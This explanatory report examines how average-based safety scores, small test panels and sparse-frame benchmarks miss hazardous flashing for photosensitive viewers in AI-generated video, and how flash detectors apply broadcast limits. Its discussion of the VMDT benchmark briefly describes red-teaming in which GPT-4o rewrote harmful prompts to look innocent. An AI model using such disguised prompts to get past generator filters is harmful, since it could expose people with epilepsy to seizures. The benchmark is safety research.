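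One apparent difference may be only in wording. Jordan and Vanderheiden read the spacing clause in the ITU and Ofcom rules as permitting two quick flashes, a half-second pause and two more quick flashes. But ITU presents the spacing only as a clarification of the three-flash limit, and four flashes within a second exceed that limit regardless of spacing.

None of the five standards specifies how quickly brightness has to change for the change to count. Read literally, they could count a glow that builds over three-quarters of a second as half a flash, though it does not look like one. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest a cut-off of 66 milliseconds, or two frames at 30 frames per second, and note that no experiment on photosensitive people bears on the choice. Turning up a display also makes brightness changes larger, so a permitted change of just under 20 cd/m2 becomes almost 50 cd/m2 on a screen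 set to 500 cd/m2. Jordan and Vanderheiden would still keep the present threshold for most purposes, since studies find that people indoors tend to set their screens near or below 200 cd/m2.

W3C is drafting a successor, WCAG 3. Its flashing requirement, *No flashing over threshold*, repeats the WCAG 2.2 thresholds for now but leaves one size limit blank, and W3C says the exact values are likely to change. The draft makes an exception for flashing that is essential to the content. It would also let a page comply by respecting a user setting that turns flashing off, but this would not help people who do not yet know they are photosensitive. According to the draft, most of those affected do not know.

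In the newest advice, the Epilepsy Foundation's 2026 consensus, Fisher and colleagues tell designers of games, films, television, web videos and virtual reality to avoid bright flashing patterns at 10 to 20 flashes a second, repetitive colour flashes, and still or oscillating stripes of about one to eight pairs per degree. For a viewer two metres from the screen, each pair is between about 4 mm and 3.5 cm wide. The advice is easier to remember than the broadcasting rules and covers the most dangerous part of each range, but it does not replace them. A designer who avoided only 10 to 20 flashes a second would let through the failing clip in the worked example, which flashes five times a second.

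## How does an average hide a harm this rare?

An audience's average risk depends on the size of each group in it as well as on how much danger each group faces. If w is a group's share of the audience and r is the risk to each of its members, the mean risk is the sum over all the groups:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wᵢrᵢ

For flashing images, two groups are enough: the people who are susceptible and everyone else. Suppose that one viewer in 4,000 is susceptible, that a susceptible viewer has a 10% chance of a seizure from a particular hazardous clip, and that nobody else has any. The 10% is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The true figure would depend on the clip, the screen and how closely the person was watching. (The Pokémon broadcast would imply about 32%, if one child in 4,000 was susceptible.) The mean risk is then

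R = (1/4,000 × 0.10) + (3,999/4,000 × 0) = 0.000025, or 0.0025%.

A million viewers of the clip would include about 250 susceptible people, and about 25 of them would have a seizure. That is an average risk of 0.0025%, which a safety score rounded to one decimal place would show as 0.0%. A children's audience might contain twice the share of susceptible viewers, which would double the average to 0.005%, but the score would still be 0.0%.

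A trivial benefit to other viewers can also offset the harm in the average. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a video generator by counting viewers who report any ill effect. A clip from the old version gives 1% of viewers mild eye strain. The new version lowers this to 0.99% but adds hazardous flashing. Among a million viewers, 100 fewer have eye strain and 25 more have seizures, so the count falls by 75 and the new version looks safer.

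Average ratings hide the harm in the same way. If viewers score a clip out of 100 and a seizure counts as a drop from 100 to 0, the seizures lower the mean by 0.0025 points. The mean would still rise if everyone else rated the clip 0.003 points higher, a difference no viewer could notice.

### Averages over outputs and over frames

Most clips from a generator don't flash. If one clip in 1,000 exceeded a published limit (again an invented figure), 99.9% of clips would pass. Averaged over viewers as well, the risk per viewing would be 1/1,000 × 1/4,000 × 0.10, or one in 40 million, but a billion viewings would still produce about 25 seizures.

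That calculation assumes that people watch every clip equally often. An average over outputs gives each clip the same weight, but on a video platform one clip can draw a million views while most draw a handful. If the popular clip is hazardous, it alone could cause 25 seizures. A test can also miss the problem by chance, since a random sample of 1,000 clips from this generator would have a 37% chance of containing no hazardous clips. If the flashing occurs mainly in a few kinds of scene, a test with few such scenes would be even more likely to miss it.

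An average over frames can hide the hazard even when the test includes the hazardous clip. A simple measure of a video's steadiness could be the mean difference between consecutive frames. Suppose a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second is still except for one second of flashing, when 30% of the screen changes brightness ten times, each time by 40% of the available range. On the 200 cd/m2 screen that the standards assume, each change is 80 cd/m2, four times the threshold. The ten changes make five flashes in one second, which exceeds the ITU's limit on rate, and the flashing area exceeds its limit on area.

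The score shrinks each time the average takes in more of the clip.

| What the average covers | Mean change in brightness from one frame to the next |
|---|---|
| The flashing part of the screen, when it changes | 40% |
| The whole screen, when part of it changes | 12% |
| The whole screen, over the second of flashing | 4% |
| The whole screen, over all ten seconds | 0.4% |

The last figure comes from ten changes of 12%, divided by the 299 steps between 300 frames. A slow fade from black to white over the same ten seconds contains no flashes but would score almost the same, 0.33%. Faint film grain that changed every pixel by 1% of the range at each step would score 1%, more than twice as much as the flashing. Adding 50 seconds of still footage would lower the hazardous clip's score to 0.07% without making it safer. If the test counted brightening as positive and darkening as negative, the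 five rises and five falls would cancel and the clip would score zero.

This makes the average over frames worse than the other two. The mean risk per viewer is tiny, but it is still an estimate of harm, and multiplying it by a million viewers gives the 25 seizures. A mean change of 0.4% doesn't reveal the hazard, because the flashing clip and a harmless fade can have the same score. The broadcasting limits avoid this problem because they apply to a clip's worst second.

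### How many viewers would a test panel need?

If a developer skipped the scores and showed the clip to a panel of people before release, the panel would probably include no one who is susceptible. If a share p of the population is susceptible, the chance that a panel of n randomly chosen viewers includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1/4,000, that chance is 97.5% for a panel of 100 and 78% for a panel of 1,000.

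To have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person, the developer needs a panel of n people, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. That is about 12,000 people at a prevalence of one in 4,000, and about 30,000 at the lower estimate of one in 10,000. But under the assumed 10% risk, a susceptible person would probably watch the clip unharmed, so a 95% chance of at least one seizure requires about 120,000 people at the higher prevalence.

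| Panel size | Chance of no susceptible viewer, at 1 in 4,000 | Chance of no susceptible viewer, at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of no seizure, at 1 in 4,000 and 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 77.9% | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| 12,000 | 5.0% | 30.1% | 74.1% |
| 30,000 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| 120,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5.0% |

Drug researchers use the same formula to work out how high the risk of a side effect could still be when nobody in a trial has it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit, at 95% confidence, as the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of patients. For trials of more than about 30 people, this is close to 3/n, which researchers call the rule of three. If 1,000 people watched a clip and nobody had a seizure, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3%. That is 120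 times the mean risk of the hazardous clip, so the result would be almost no evidence of whether the clip was hazardous.

Regulators accept that trials have this limit. For drugs that patients take long term for non-life-threatening conditions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally recommends testing on about 1,500 people. Its guidance to drug makers, *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), states that no trial programme can be large enough to detect every safety problem, and that some risks will appear only once tens of thousands or millions of patients take the drug. A random group of 1,500 people would have a 31% chance of including at least one person with photosensitive epilepsy.

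Researchers who want to study a rare reaction have to enrol many more patients. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a protocol for a study of a herbal injection, starts from an earlier finding that 0.079% of patients had an adverse reaction. At that rate, about 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction, and the researchers plan to enrol 20,000 so that they can also estimate how often reactions occur. These reactions are about 30 times as common as a seizure in the example.

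A video panel would probably do worse than the formula suggests. Volunteers for paid testing are likely to be adults, whereas photosensitive epilepsy usually begins between the ages of 7 and 19, and people who know they have it would have good reason to stay away. Showing each volunteer more clips doesn't make up for the missing people. If 1,000 people each watch 100 clips and none of them is photosensitive, none of the 100,000 viewings could have provoked a seizure.

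The panel might also fail to notice a seizure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In VICE's *It’s Not Just Cyberpunk, Video Games Need to Take Epilepsy More Seriously*, a player named Josh said he had always assumed it was normal to feel drunk and dull after a long gaming session. He was 25 when he realised that he was having seizures. According to the article, he had one while playing *Rock Band* with his roommates, who thought he was acting normally. Someone like Josh could have a seizure while on a test panel and still report that the clip was fine.

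A panel needs far fewer viewers if all of them are susceptible. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three applies within subgroups too. If each photosensitive viewer has a 10% risk, a panel of 29 would have a 95% chance of at least one seizure, the same as a panel of 120,000 random viewers. Nobody should run that test on an unscreened clip, but the comparison shows that random sampling wastes nearly all of its effort on people the clip cannot harm.

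### Cyberpunk 2077

The large commercial video game *Cyberpunk 2077* shows what can happen when a company relies on ordinary testing. CD Projekt Red released it on 10 December 2020, after three delays. Three days earlier, Liana Ruppert, a Game Informer editor who has epilepsy, had published a warning to other players, *Cyberpunk 2077 Epileptic PSA* (Ruppert, 2020). While playing the game for review, she had one major seizure and several times felt close to another. She traced the major seizure to a recurring sequence called a braindance, in which the player's character puts on a headset with rapidly blinking red and white lights. Players could not avoid the sequence because it is part of the main story.

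On a conference call four days after the release, joint chief executive Adam Kiciński explained why the game ran badly on older consoles (transcript in CD Projekt, 2020). He said that an internal quality-assurance department had tested the game alongside outside companies. The pandemic had reduced the number of outside testers, because they could work only in their companies' test centres, but Kiciński did not consider this a major cause of the problems. He admitted that managers had "ignored the signals" that the older-console versions needed more time.

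Microsoft and Sony also had to certify the game for their consoles. A developer who searched both companies' certification requirements on VICE's behalf found no specific mention of epilepsy. Microsoft's accessibility documents did mention photosensitivity, but VICE could not establish whether either company would have blocked a game over it. With rare exceptions, US regulations do not require game makers to test for images that could trigger seizures or to warn about them, according to the Washington Post report *How one journalist helped change 'Cyberpunk 2077' after having seizure during game* (Favis, 2021).

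The company responded quickly. Before Ruppert's article, the only warning was in the licence agreement, which few players read. By release day the company had added a separate warning at the start of the game, advising people with a personal or family history of symptoms to see a doctor first, as GamesRadar+ reported in *Cyberpunk 2077 adds a new "risk of seizure" warning message*. A day later, according to the notes for CD Projekt Red's *Hotfix 1.04*, it smoothed out the effect itself and reduced the flashes "in frequency and magnitude", both of which the broadcasting standards limit. Ruppert, who advised the developers without pay, told Favis that the new animation conveyed the same thing as the old one. She also said other risky effects remained, including one in the main menu, and that she had had a second, milder seizure while playing.

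Even a team of 500 testers would have had an 88% chance of including nobody with photosensitive epilepsy, so testing may have missed the problem because no tester was susceptible. But a tester may instead have raised the problem and been overruled, as happened with the warnings about older consoles, and VICE concluded that nobody outside the company knew what had gone wrong. The published accounts also don't include measurements of the original flashing, so they don't show whether it exceeded the standards' limits.

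They do show that the process had no step that reliably caught the hazard, and that finding it before release depended on one reviewer's medical history. An analyst on the conference call mentioned more than 8 million pre-orders. If those buyers were a cross-section of the population, about 2,000 of them were photosensitive. At the assumed 10% risk, the original sequence would have caused about 200 seizures.

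Other companies looked for flashing directly. Two developers told VICE that Nintendo uses what they called a "seizure robot" to check games for dangerous images, and one of them had to edit a scene it flagged. Ubisoft, a French publisher, began routine testing in 2008, after a ten-year-old had a seizure while playing one of its games. Its developers ran a nightclub scene in *The Division 2* through software that checked for flashing, and would not release the scene until it passed. These checks examine the image, so they don't depend on having a photosensitive tester.

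### Hidden groups in medical imaging

Researchers who test software for reading X-rays have met a similar problem. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used "hidden stratification" to describe data with unrecognised subsets, on which a system may do much worse than its overall score suggests.

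Their most striking example was a program for detecting pneumothorax on X-rays. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. They measured the program's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to what the original version's developers had reported. A radiologist then reviewed the program's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out.

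Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore scored patients with and without a chest drain separately. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The program had apparently learned to detect the drain, which is a sign that a doctor has already diagnosed and treated the condition. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, the overall score came mostly from patients who no longer needed a diagnosis. The program was worst at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

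Another of their examples fits the group-risk formula more directly. A program for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. If it had missed every subtle fracture, the overall figure would have fallen to about 93%, and someone would probably have investigated the drop. Photosensitive viewers are a far smaller fraction of the total. If a clip gave all of them seizures, the share of viewers unharmed would fall from 100% to 99.975%.

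These results come from old programs, and the size of the gap varies in later systems. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison with another program and found an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found a smaller gap, 0.840 to 0.812, for MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. The model in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), designed to find missed cases, did about equally well without drains, while the AUC of rival systems fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. So developers can shrink this particular gap, but they first have to know it exists.

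Researchers now also use software to search for groups that nobody has labelled. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test a program that detects an enlarged heart. Its accuracy was 0.87 on the tenth of the images they held back for testing. When they divided the patients by recorded characteristics such as age, sex and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by visual similarity and the program's predictions, and accuracy ranged more widely, from 0.61 to 0.92. This was partly because an enlarged heart was much more common in some groups than in others. But in the worst group, the program labelled nearly every heart as enlarged, including 98% of the normal ones.

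A group as small as photosensitive viewers would be hard to find with the same method. The smallest of the 15 groups had 223 of the 22,281 test images, or 1%. A group that made up one in 4,000 images would have had only five or six, too few to measure accuracy with confidence.

A more basic difference is that the hidden groups in these studies were groups of images, which an algorithm could find from the images themselves. Photosensitive people are a group of viewers, and sorting clips can't identify them. Sorting could find the hazardous clips, but nobody needs an algorithm to discover that category, because broadcasters have published a definition of it since the 1990s. In medicine, missing labels are often the main obstacle. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information developers have on record. The developer of a video generator,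 however, can measure flash rate, brightness and area in any clip the generator produces.

### Would weighting by severity solve the problem?

The average counts a seizure the same as eye strain, and an obvious remedy is to multiply each harm by its severity before averaging. This severity-weighted mean does correct the comparison between the two versions of the generator. The new version spared 100 people mild eye strain but gave 25 people seizures, so it scores worse if a seizure counts for more than four cases of eye strain, and almost anyone would set the weight far higher. At a weight of 10,000, the seizures add 0.25 points of harm per viewer, while ending the eye strain altogether would remove only 0.01.

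However, a weight can only multiply harm that the test has detected. In a random panel of 1,000 viewers, there is a 97.5% chance that nobody has a seizure, and the estimated harm is then zero even with a weight of 10,000. In most of the remaining cases one person has a seizure, and the estimate jumps to 10 points per viewer, 40 times the true value. Raising the weight to 100,000 would make those rare estimates ten times larger and leave the zeros unchanged. Weighting doesn't help the average over frames either, because a mean change of 0.4% contains no record of harm to weight. Giving extra weight to rapid, opposing changes in brightness over a large area would amount to building a flash detector.

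The weighted mean also lets small benefits to many people offset seizures in a few. At a weight of 10,000, the benefits outweigh the seizures if everyone else gains a little more than 0.25 points of enjoyment from the clip. Some people would accept that trade if the benefit were real and the harm unavoidable. Flashing in a video rarely meets those conditions, since an editor can usually slow or dim it. CD Projekt Red published a safer version of its sequence four days after Ruppert's article.

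Weighting also cannot show how the risk is spread. A clip that gave every viewer a one-in-40,000 chance of a seizure would have the same weighted mean as a clip that gave one viewer in 4,000 a 10% chance. The second clip would put a few people in serious danger, which an editor could remove by changing a known feature of the image. The FDA's guidance asks drug makers to describe the nature, frequency and severity of each risk, which a single score would merge.

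A severity-weighted mean can work when its inputs come from outside the panel. A developer could take the size of the susceptible group from population studies, estimate that group's risk from the clip's measured flashes, and choose a weight for a seizure. The mean would then reflect the hazard even if nobody on the panel was photosensitive. But the developer would already have estimated the risk to susceptible viewers, and could report that 10% directly instead of multiplying it by 1/4,000.

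## What do current safety tests of generated video measure?

Most published safety tests of video generators measure whether a model will produce offensive, illegal or misleading content when asked. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method of scoring the results. Only one of four video safety benchmarks explicitly lists photosensitive epilepsy as a risk, and its scores come from ten still images per clip, which can't show how fast the clip flashes. Video quality tests measure flicker, but a hazardous clip and a harmless one can get the same score.

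### How generated media can come to flash

Generated video can exceed the ITU's limits most simply when a user requests something that flashes, such as a concert, a thunderstorm or a sequence of fast cuts, because a model that follows instructions well will reproduce the lights or the cuts. Newer models create more opportunities for this. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Google released in November 2026, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, up from a maximum of 10, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026). Google says the model handles movement and cuts between shots with less distortion than its predecessor. Users can also change a finished clip's background or lighting, among other things, by conversation, so a clip that passed a check could exceed a limit after an edit.

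A generator can also add flicker that nobody requested, by drawing the same surface a little lighter or darker from one frame to the next. Most flicker of this kind is probably too faint or too local to matter. It would exceed the broadcasting limits only if it were strong, fast and widespread at once. A shimmering texture is unlikely to do that, but a whole scene that pulses in brightness could.

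Language models can also write the code for an animation, a web page or a game. The user's device then draws the images, so there is no video to check until someone runs the code. *WCAG 2.3.1 Flash Test* (Moskalenko, 2026) lists some sources of flashing on web pages, including animated banners, notification badges, background videos, and parts of a page that redraw rapidly. Some flashing appears only when the user scrolls or moves the pointer over something, and Moskalenko advises testers to record the screen while they use the page. The guide appears on the blog of a company that offers a flash-checking tool, and its examples are ordinary web pages, so it doesn't show how often AI-written pages flash.

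Researchers have tested flashing that users request, but only roughly. Unrequested flicker and AI-written code are plausible sources of hazardous flashing, but nobody seems to have published how often either produces it.

### Four safety benchmarks

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 kinds of harm that a generated video could cause, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. The list includes pornography, gore, discrimination, copyright infringement and misinformation, but not photosensitivity. Three of the 14 are "temporal risks", in which each frame looks harmless but the sequence does not. Flashing would fit that description well, but the definitions concern what the sequence depicts, such as a harmful message that emerges from a series of subtitles.

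The team ran a subset of the prompts through nine generators. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, rated how closely the frames of each clip matched the definition of the harm. Clips rated above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, and at least three people rated each one. The volunteers had to be adults in good physical and mental health, a sensible precaution with upsetting material. This requirement would probably have excluded anyone with diagnosed epilepsy, and even without it, a panel of 60 was very unlikely to include a photosensitive viewer.

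*SAFESORA*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues, also from 2024, had crowdworkers label 57,333 generated clips. They could choose from 12 harm labels adapted from film ratings and advertising standards. Eleven cover subjects such as sex, violence, terrorism and animal abuse. The last is "Other Harmful Content", which the workers' guide does not define. Roughly 780 clips, about 6% of those labelled harmful, have this label. A worker who felt unwell after a flashing clip could have chosen it, but the label does not record the reason.

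SafeSora could still help show whether video generators produce flicker that the prompt didn't request. About half of its prompts are neutral, and the clips are available for research, so researchers could run flash-detection software on them. The results would provide little evidence about current models, however, because some of the generators produced clips of only 8 or 16 frames.

The benchmark that does include photosensitivity is *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers several aspects of trustworthiness. It lists 13 categories of harmful video, including "physical harm", for which photosensitive epilepsy is the main example. The researchers drafted the first prompts for this category by hand, then used GPT-4o to polish them and rewrite each one to look innocent. They measured how often seven generators failed to refuse a prompt and how often the resulting video was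 harmful. The four open-source models refused no prompts. Some commercial filters that blocked sexual content still let physical-harm prompts through. The team concluded that none of the seven models was robust enough, especially on physical harm and intellectual property.

This is some evidence that generators will attempt flashing effects on request, but much weaker evidence that the clips were hazardous. GPT-4o judged each clip from the text of the prompt and ten evenly spaced frames, although the paper describes rapid flashing as "undetectable in static frames". Two researchers reviewed 435 of its verdicts across all categories. They agreed with 85.5% overall but only 77.1% for physical harm, the third-lowest of the 13 categories. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the clips were hazardous, because a person can see that a clip flashes but would struggle to tell by eye whether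 its brightness changes by 15 cd/m2 or by 25.

The overall score gives photosensitivity little weight. If each of the 13 categories has the same number of prompts, a generator that made a hazardous clip for every physical-harm prompt and no harmful clips for any other prompt would have a harmful-video rate of 1/13, or about 8%. Every model in the study had a higher rate than that, and the lowest was 10%, for Amazon's Nova Reel.

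The newest of the four benchmarks, *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests models that animate a starting image. It pairs images with text instructions that may each be harmless alone but together lead to a harmful video. Its ten categories include violence, self-harm, privacy and animal cruelty, and no category name refers to photosensitivity. The team ran two of its five generators at 8 frames per second, which allows at most four flashes a second if light and dark frames alternate. The low frame rates of older generators limited flashing by accident, but a clip at 24 frames per second could flash 12 times a second, which is in the most dangerous range.

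| Benchmark | Prompts | Harm categories | Photosensitivity | Judge and what it receives | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench (Miao and colleagues) | 5,151, of which 689 used | 14 | not listed | GPT-4o, one frame per second; volunteers, full video | mean of 14 category rates |
| SafeSora (Dai and colleagues) | 14,711 | 12 | not listed, but "other" is undefined | crowdworkers, full video; moderation model, 8 frames | share of clips judged safe |
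| VMDT (Potter and colleagues) | 780 | 13 | example of "physical harm" | GPT-4o, 10 frames | average rate of harmful videos |
| SafeGen-Bench (Ma and colleagues) | 392, each with an image | 10 | no category named for it | GPT-4o, several frames | mean of 10 category scores |

### Why a few still frames cannot show flashing

In the failing clip from the earlier worked example, which runs at 30 frames per second, part of the screen flashes five times a second. A judge that receives one frame per second gets frames 1, 31, 61 and so on. These frames are exactly five flashes apart, so the area is equally dark in all of them and the clip looks like a still picture to the judge.

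Ten evenly spaced frames from a five-second version would be frames 1, 16, 31 and so on, and the area would alternate between dark and light. A clip whose lighting changed only every half-second would produce the same ten images, but it would flash once a second, which is well within the limit. A judge shown only these images could not tell which clip was hazardous.

A judge generally needs more than two frames per flash to follow regular flashing, so it needs more than six frames a second to recognise three flashes a second, and more than 20 to recognise ten. At one frame per second, it can follow only flashing slower than one flash every two seconds. If a ten-second clip contains one second of flashing, the judge may receive only one frame from that second.

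To measure the flash rate, the judge also needs the time between frames. One of the generators in VMDT makes one-second clips, so ten frames would be enough to follow flashing at just under five flashes a second. However, the judge's instructions include neither the length of the clip nor the time of each frame. GPT-4o could still label such a clip harmful because it detected strobe lights in the frames or the prompt mentioned them, but that label would be based on the clip's subject, not its flash rate.

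Miao and colleagues argue that sampling one frame per second is enough because current models produced only gradual, subtle changes between frames. They add that GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of the volunteers, who watched the whole video. Both arguments are reasonable for gore or nudity, which usually stays visible for a while. But the correlation covers only the 14 harms on their list, and two of the three temporal risks had the lowest correlations, at 0.70 and 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the misuse of public figures. The argument about gradual changes also gets weaker as generators become able to make cuts.

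Choosing the frames more carefully would help only a little. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a substitute for their crowdworkers, they picked the frames whose pixels differed most from those of neighbouring frames. In a flashing clip, this would tend to select frames from the flashing, but the judge would still have no information about how close together they were. The team reports that extra frames reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people about which of two videos was better, but their figures for harmlessness show no clear trend. For one version of the model, agreement was 62% with one frame, 65% with two, 59% with four and 63% with eight. A newer model than GPT-4o might make better use of more frames, but it could not detect flashes that fell between them.

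Striped patterns are easier to detect in still frames than flashes are, because a single image shows how many light and dark bars there are and how much of the screen they cover, though not whether they move or swap places. A benchmark could therefore use the same still frames to check for some hazardous patterns if it had a category for them. Dedicated flash detectors avoid gaps between sampled frames by comparing every frame with the next.

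### Testing for harm to particular groups

*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (2026) reports tests of ten image models and two video models for harms to particular groups. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of five themes: sunbeds as safe, stigma against overweight people, alcohol as safe during pregnancy, vaping as healthy, and smoking as cool for teenagers. They submitted each prompt twice to every image model and once to every video model. Two reviewers independently decided whether each result was potentially harmful, and a third settled disagreements.

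The researchers judged that 521 of the 1,000 image submissions, or 52%, had produced something potentially harmful. For the video models, the rate was 52% for OpenAI's Sora and 30% for Google's Flow. The researchers also broke down the image results by theme and model. The rate was 43% for alcohol in pregnancy and 64% for vaping. Individual models ranged from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve, so a buyer who saw only the overall 52% would learn almost nothing about either of these two models.

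The study shows that a small team can choose a group, write prompts about a danger to it and publish a separate result. Pregnant women are a minority of viewers, but the result for alcohol did not depend on how many there are. The design would need to change for photosensitivity, because reviewers would need a measurement to judge a flashing clip, while a reviewer who is not pregnant can recognise a picture that promotes drinking in pregnancy.

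### What flicker scores reward

Quality benchmarks come closer to such a measurement. VBench, a set of quality tests for video generators that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, includes a score for temporal flickering. For each pair of consecutive frames, software takes the absolute difference in value at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and averages it over the image. If D₁ is the average difference between the first two frames, D₂ the next, and so on for a clip of T frames, the score is

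S = 1 − (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ₋₁) / (255 × (T − 1)), where the last term in the sum is the difference between frames T − 1 and T.

A still clip scores 1, and any change lowers the score. VBench uses prompts for static scenes so ordinary movement does not count as flicker. This is a sensible way to find models that make a still vase shimmer. But the score is another average over frames, so it has the weakness already described, and it ignores the order and timing of the changes.

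The ten-second clip from the previous section illustrates this. It contains one second of hazardous flashing, made up of ten changes in brightness. The table compares it with four harmless clips of the same length, treating changes in brightness as changes in pixel value.

| Ten-second clip | Flickering score | Exceeds the flash limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Still picture | 1.000 | no |
| Slow fade from black to white | 0.997 | no |
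| Ten changes, one each second | 0.996 | no |
| The same ten changes, all within one second | 0.996 | yes |
| Faint film grain throughout | 0.990 | no |

The two clips with ten changes have the same score, although one flashes once every two seconds and the other five times in one second. The score also does not depend on the direction of the changes, so an area that brightens in ten equal steps would score the same as one that alternately brightens and darkens in ten steps of that size. The first does not flash at all, but the second flashes five times if each step is large enough to count. A developer who chose between versions of a model by this score would reduce flicker on average, which might reduce hazardous flashing too, but no score shows that a clip is within the limits.

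Flashing can also raise a video's score on other quality measures. Dai and colleagues compared the first frame of each clip with the later ones to estimate how much happens in it. They used the result to predict which of two clips people would find more informative, and matched people's choices 73% of the time. If a larger difference counts as more activity, as their description implies, strong flashing would make a clip score as more informative. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a measure would need a separate check for flashing.

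### What developers have published

Developers usually report safety tests in a system card or model card, a public summary that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes tests with thousands of adversarial prompts in six categories: sexual content with and without the likeness of a real person, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion, and extremism or hate. OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measured what share of the unsafe videos its filters blocked. This ranged from 95.1% for violence to 99.7% for self-harm. The card reports no test for photosensitivity and contains no seizure warning.

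The filters scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts for breaches of OpenAI's policies. According to the card's summary, those policies prohibit content intended to incite "the suffering of others", which might cover a clip made to hurt people with epilepsy. They do not mention flashing, so there is no obvious reason why a filter enforcing them would block a concert scene that accidentally exceeded the limits.

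OpenAI also applied stricter limits to users it believed were under 18 and tried to keep Sora's public feed suitable for teenagers. These protections reached many of the people most at risk of photosensitive seizures, but they dealt with age-inappropriate content, privacy and unwanted contact. A flashing cartoon can raise none of these concerns. OpenAI ended the Sora product on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on its page *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

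A developer may have run a test that its model card doesn't mention. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as "essential, summarized information" that the company may update, and the company's *Gemini Omni* page presents its list of evaluation types as incomplete. OpenAI may have screened Sora 2 for flashing without mentioning it, as Nintendo seems to have done with its games, so such testing of Sora 2 is accurately described as "not reported". But an outsider can't judge whether a generator is safe for photosensitive viewers from a test whose method and results are secret.

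Hazardous flashing is harder to check for in world models, which generate an environment that the user can move around in, as Google DeepMind's Genie does. As in a video game, the images depend on what the user does, so a developer can't scan every possible session before release. Console makers already warn players about seizures. In its *Health and Safety* notice, PlayStation says that certain light patterns can trigger seizures even in people with no history of epilepsy, and tells players with symptoms to stop at once. A developer of world models could easily add a similar warning that some people are at risk, but users still wouldn't know whether the worlds they are about to enter contain hazardous flashing.

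## How well can software find hazardous flashing?

A flash detector measures every frame of a clip, so it can find flashing that a judge shown ten still images would miss. It is a surrogate test, used in place of exposing a susceptible person to the clip. Before such software existed, checking one minute of suspect video by hand, frame by frame, could take 30 to 60 minutes, according to Jordan and Vanderheiden. Some programs now analyze video in real time. How far to trust them depends mostly on whether they apply the published limits or estimate risk another way. Their developers have published very little about how often they are wrong.

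### How a detector works

A program that applies the published limits starts by converting each pixel to luminance. The red, green and blue values in a video file aren't proportional to light, so the program first turns each one into a light intensity between 0 and 1. It then combines the three. Trace Center's *Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT) User Guide*, the manual for a free detector from the University of Maryland, gives the formula

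L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Multiplying L by 200 gives the luminance in cd/m2 on the screen that the standards assume. A mid-grey pixel, stored as 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, comes out at about 43 cd/m2, not 100.

The weights matter because green contributes about ten times as much luminance as blue. *Flikcer* (Kothari and Srivastava, 2021) describes a browser extension that omits the weights and averages the stored red, green and blue values before converting. Pure green and pure blue have the same average, so the extension would find no change in a screen that alternated between them. With the weighted formula, the change is 129 cd/m2, more than six times the threshold.

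Next, the program tracks each pixel's luminance over time to find its peaks and valleys. It adds up the changes between frames until the direction reverses, then compares the total with the threshold. Comparing only consecutive frames could miss a large change, because at 60 frames per second a rise of 24 cd/m2 might take three frames, with a rise of only 8 cd/m2 in each.

It then adds up the area of all the pixels that rise or fall together. At high frame rates, a change can spread across the screen over several frames, so the software needs a limit on how far apart in time pixels can change and still be counted together. Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest 20 milliseconds as a working value, because no experiment on photosensitive people has addressed the question.

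The fourth step is to count the changes that are large enough in both brightness and area. The program slides the one-second window along the clip, one frame at a time, and fails the clip if any window exceeds the limit of three flashes. To do this, it must keep a full second of video in memory. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that one real-time system stored only eight frames and so might miss irregular flashing. Flikcer's published code counts in consecutive blocks of about a second instead of a sliding window, so it can split a burst of flashing between two blocks.

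Finally, the program repeats the count for changes to or from saturated red, and searches the frames for bold stripes.

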